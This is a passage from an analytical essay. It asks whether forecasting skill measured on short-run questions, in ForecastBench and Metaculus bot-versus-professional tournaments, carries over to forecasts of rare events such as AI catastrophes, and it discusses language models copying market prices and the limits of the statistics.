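| Three or more | 46% | The 3% forecast, by at least 58 to 1 |

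So after 83 questions, the chance of having reached 20 to 1 would still be slightly less than even, and in about one case in twelve the evidence would point fairly strongly to the wrong forecaster.

The pace is slow because the events are rare, even though the two forecasts are far apart, with an odds ratio of 8.1. If the forecasts had been 26% and 74%, which have the same odds ratio, and one of them was right, about six questions would be enough on average to favour it by 20 to 1. Numeric questions can be just as informative. If two forecasters' bell curves have the same width and their centres are one standard deviation apart, about six questions are again enough on average. We could therefore learn as much about two people's skill on trends from six independent benchmark results as we would about their skill on catastrophes from 83 or more potential disasters.

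Forecasters have the same difficulty learning from their own mistakes. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 3% chance has hardly any reason to change her method when it doesn't happen.

### Language models on data series and events

Language models can answer hundreds of questions in a single round, so they provide much larger samples than panels of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores them separately on two kinds of yes-or-no question. "Dataset" questions come from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of riots. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties.

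Dataset questions are mostly trend-like and market questions mostly event-like, but both sets have exceptions. One dataset question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later, which is event-like. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one market question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which forecasters can answer from a temperature series.

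Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, compared 17 language models with 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public in 2024. The table shows Brier scores for forecasts up to six months ahead. (For market questions that had not yet resolved, they scored forecasts against the latest crowd forecast instead of the outcome.)

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions |
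|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| Public, median | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with market prices | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 |

The superforecasters beat the public on both trend-like and event-like questions, although their earlier record was mainly in world politics. This is some of the best evidence that human forecasting skill carries over to new topics and to both types of question, at least over a few months. Part of the gap is due to effort, because members of the public had about an hour for 20 questions, while superforecasters had nine days. But the public's median should have benefited from combining more answers, about 49 per question compared with about eight for the superforecasters.

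The language models were less consistent across the two kinds of question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than the public on dataset questions but less accurate on market questions. GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than Claude on market questions but much less accurate on dataset questions. The published ranking exaggerates this pattern because it lists only the ten best forecasters overall, and a model that is weak on one kind of question can only rank that high if it is strong on the other.

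### Copying the market price

A market price is itself a forecast, since it reflects the probability that a crowd of traders gives to an event. In some of its tests, ForecastBench included each question's market price in the prompt, and many models repeated it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 answers matched the price exactly. GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions in October 2025, although newer models had also taken part.

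To separate skill from copying, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting the market price unchanged. On ForecastBench's scale, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets about 50. Copying the price would have earned 70.9 in August 2026. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 when they had the price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, which indicates almost no skill on market questions.

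Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better, though a system from the company Cassi AI and the median of the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came close. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. They seem to have improved on the price, but 57 questions are too few to be sure.

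Forecasters who copy market prices can score well on event-like questions even if they can't forecast events themselves. Their scores wouldn't help us predict how well they would forecast an AI catastrophe, for which there may be no informed market to copy.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi AI's system now ranked above them on market questions. The institute gave more weight to the market result because language models have an advantage in looking up large amounts of data, while market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

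The statistics are consistent with equal accuracy, but they could also arise if either the AI systems or the superforecasters were moderately better. In tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, Cassi AI's system had a p-value of 0.41, and the other leading systems had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Because the systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, the comparison also relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

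Good Judgment objects that AI systems, which keep improving, are being compared with answers superforecasters gave in July 2024. It also objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, though teamwork and updating are essential to their method. The complaint about updating is fair, but the one about working alone is only partly right. About halfway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues moved the superforecasters into a group stage, where they could see one another's reasoning and discuss each question.

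Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on decisions about US interest rates. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning shows that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but one success is weak evidence: if the market was at 92%, the outcome favours the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. If the cut had not come, their forecast of 100% would have received an infinite penalty under the log score.

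### Metaculus's professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. Its FutureEval tournaments compare a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten bots that did best on other questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The spring 2026 questions included a trend-like one about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and an event-like one about whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

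Metaculus reports the results as head-to-head scores, where a negative number means that the bots did worse:

| Question format | April to June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| All | −20.0 | −1.3 |

In spring 2026 the 95% interval for the overall score ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the professional and bot teams were statistically indistinguishable. Good Judgment's argument that Metaculus's professionals lead in every tournament "by a large margin" is therefore out of date. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

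The bots' disadvantage shrank or disappeared in all three formats, as one would expect if better models are better at forecasting in general. The bots were ahead only on numeric questions, which fits the idea that language models forecast trends better than events. But there were only 21 continuous numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones, and Metaculus warns against putting much weight on the breakdown by format. The formats also do not correspond exactly to trend-like and event-like questions.

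Karkar and Chopra (2026) found the opposite pattern in a smaller study, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They asked four models 25 questions in each of six subjects. The models answered 84% to 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but only 40% to 56% of the finance ones. Geopolitics questions are mostly event-like, while many finance questions are trend-like, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a given day.

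The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of questions rather than the models' skill at events. Many proposed geopolitical events never happen, so answering "no" is usually right, while a share index near the question's threshold is almost as likely to finish above it as below. The study's Brier scores can't be used to check this explanation, because some of them are impossible. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions and had a reported Brier score of 0.40. If it always gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 50%, its score could not exceed 0.34, since a right answer would score at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1. Karkar and Chopra may have treated a model's confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

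The study also gave models recent news articles, which raised all four models' accuracy on finance questions but lowered three models' accuracy on entertainment questions. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then reversed its prediction after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. The habit of updating on new information might carry over between subjects, but in this study its effect on accuracy depended on the subject.

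None of these tournaments tests whether accuracy carries over to forecasts of distant catastrophes. Nearly all the scored questions resolved within months. Language models may also have different strengths from people, so a model's uneven results do not show that human skill is equally uneven.

### The case for partial transfer

Some of the skills that make a forecaster accurate apply to any subject. A calibrated forecaster has learned how often she is wrong when she feels 90% sure. She starts from how often similar things have happened, and she changes her forecast by about the right amount when news arrives. These habits should help her forecast AI laws and accidents as well as elections. The superforecasters' lead over the public on both kinds of ForecastBench question supports this.

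The argument that accuracy carries over is weaker for catastrophes because forecasters develop good forecasting habits through feedback, which Karger and colleagues describe as slow for existential risk. Forecasters also don't agree on a reference class, the set of similar past cases from which to take a base rate. Sceptics and worried forecasters can both use base rates carefully and still reach very different answers because they start from different past cases, as in the adversarial collaboration.

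A habit that improves accuracy on one kind of question can reduce it on another. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This works well for most political questions, but a similar habit probably led superforecasters to expect too little change in AI benchmarks. Nobody knows whether the same caution will be right about AI catastrophes.

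Topics also differ in how much knowledge can improve a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* notes that sports leagues use rules such as salary caps to keep teams evenly matched. In one study of sports, prediction markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by only about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on questions that were mostly about geopolitics. The essay suggests that a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may involve very little chance, so someone who fully understood AI and economics could nearly know the answer. If so, expertise should matter more than general forecasting habits on such questions, but a short-run forecasting record would be a poor guide to who has that expertise.

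The two positions make different predictions:

| Test | If skill partly transfers | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| XPT questions that close in 2030 | Participants who were accurate on the first 38 questions do better again, by a smaller margin | Their earlier accuracy says nothing about their later accuracy |
| ForecastBench's human forecasts for one to ten years ahead | Superforecasters keep part of their lead over the public | The lead disappears at longer horizons |
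| Extinction estimates of the most accurate XPT participants | They fall in a narrower range than other participants' estimates | They are as spread out as everyone else's |

The last test doesn't require new outcomes, but it is the least conclusive, because accurate forecasters might also agree because they follow the same conventions. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the 2030 results for another comparison of accuracy with beliefs, checking whether accuracy over five to eight years correlates with particular views of existential risk.

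ForecastBench could also help measure skill with small probabilities. It has more than 3,000 resolved market questions, and Dominus reports that about half had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Those are enough to test whether forecasters can tell events with a 3% chance from those with a 0.4% chance, if they don't see the prices. Forecasters who passed would have shown a skill needed to estimate the chance of extinction, but only on events for which past cases exist.
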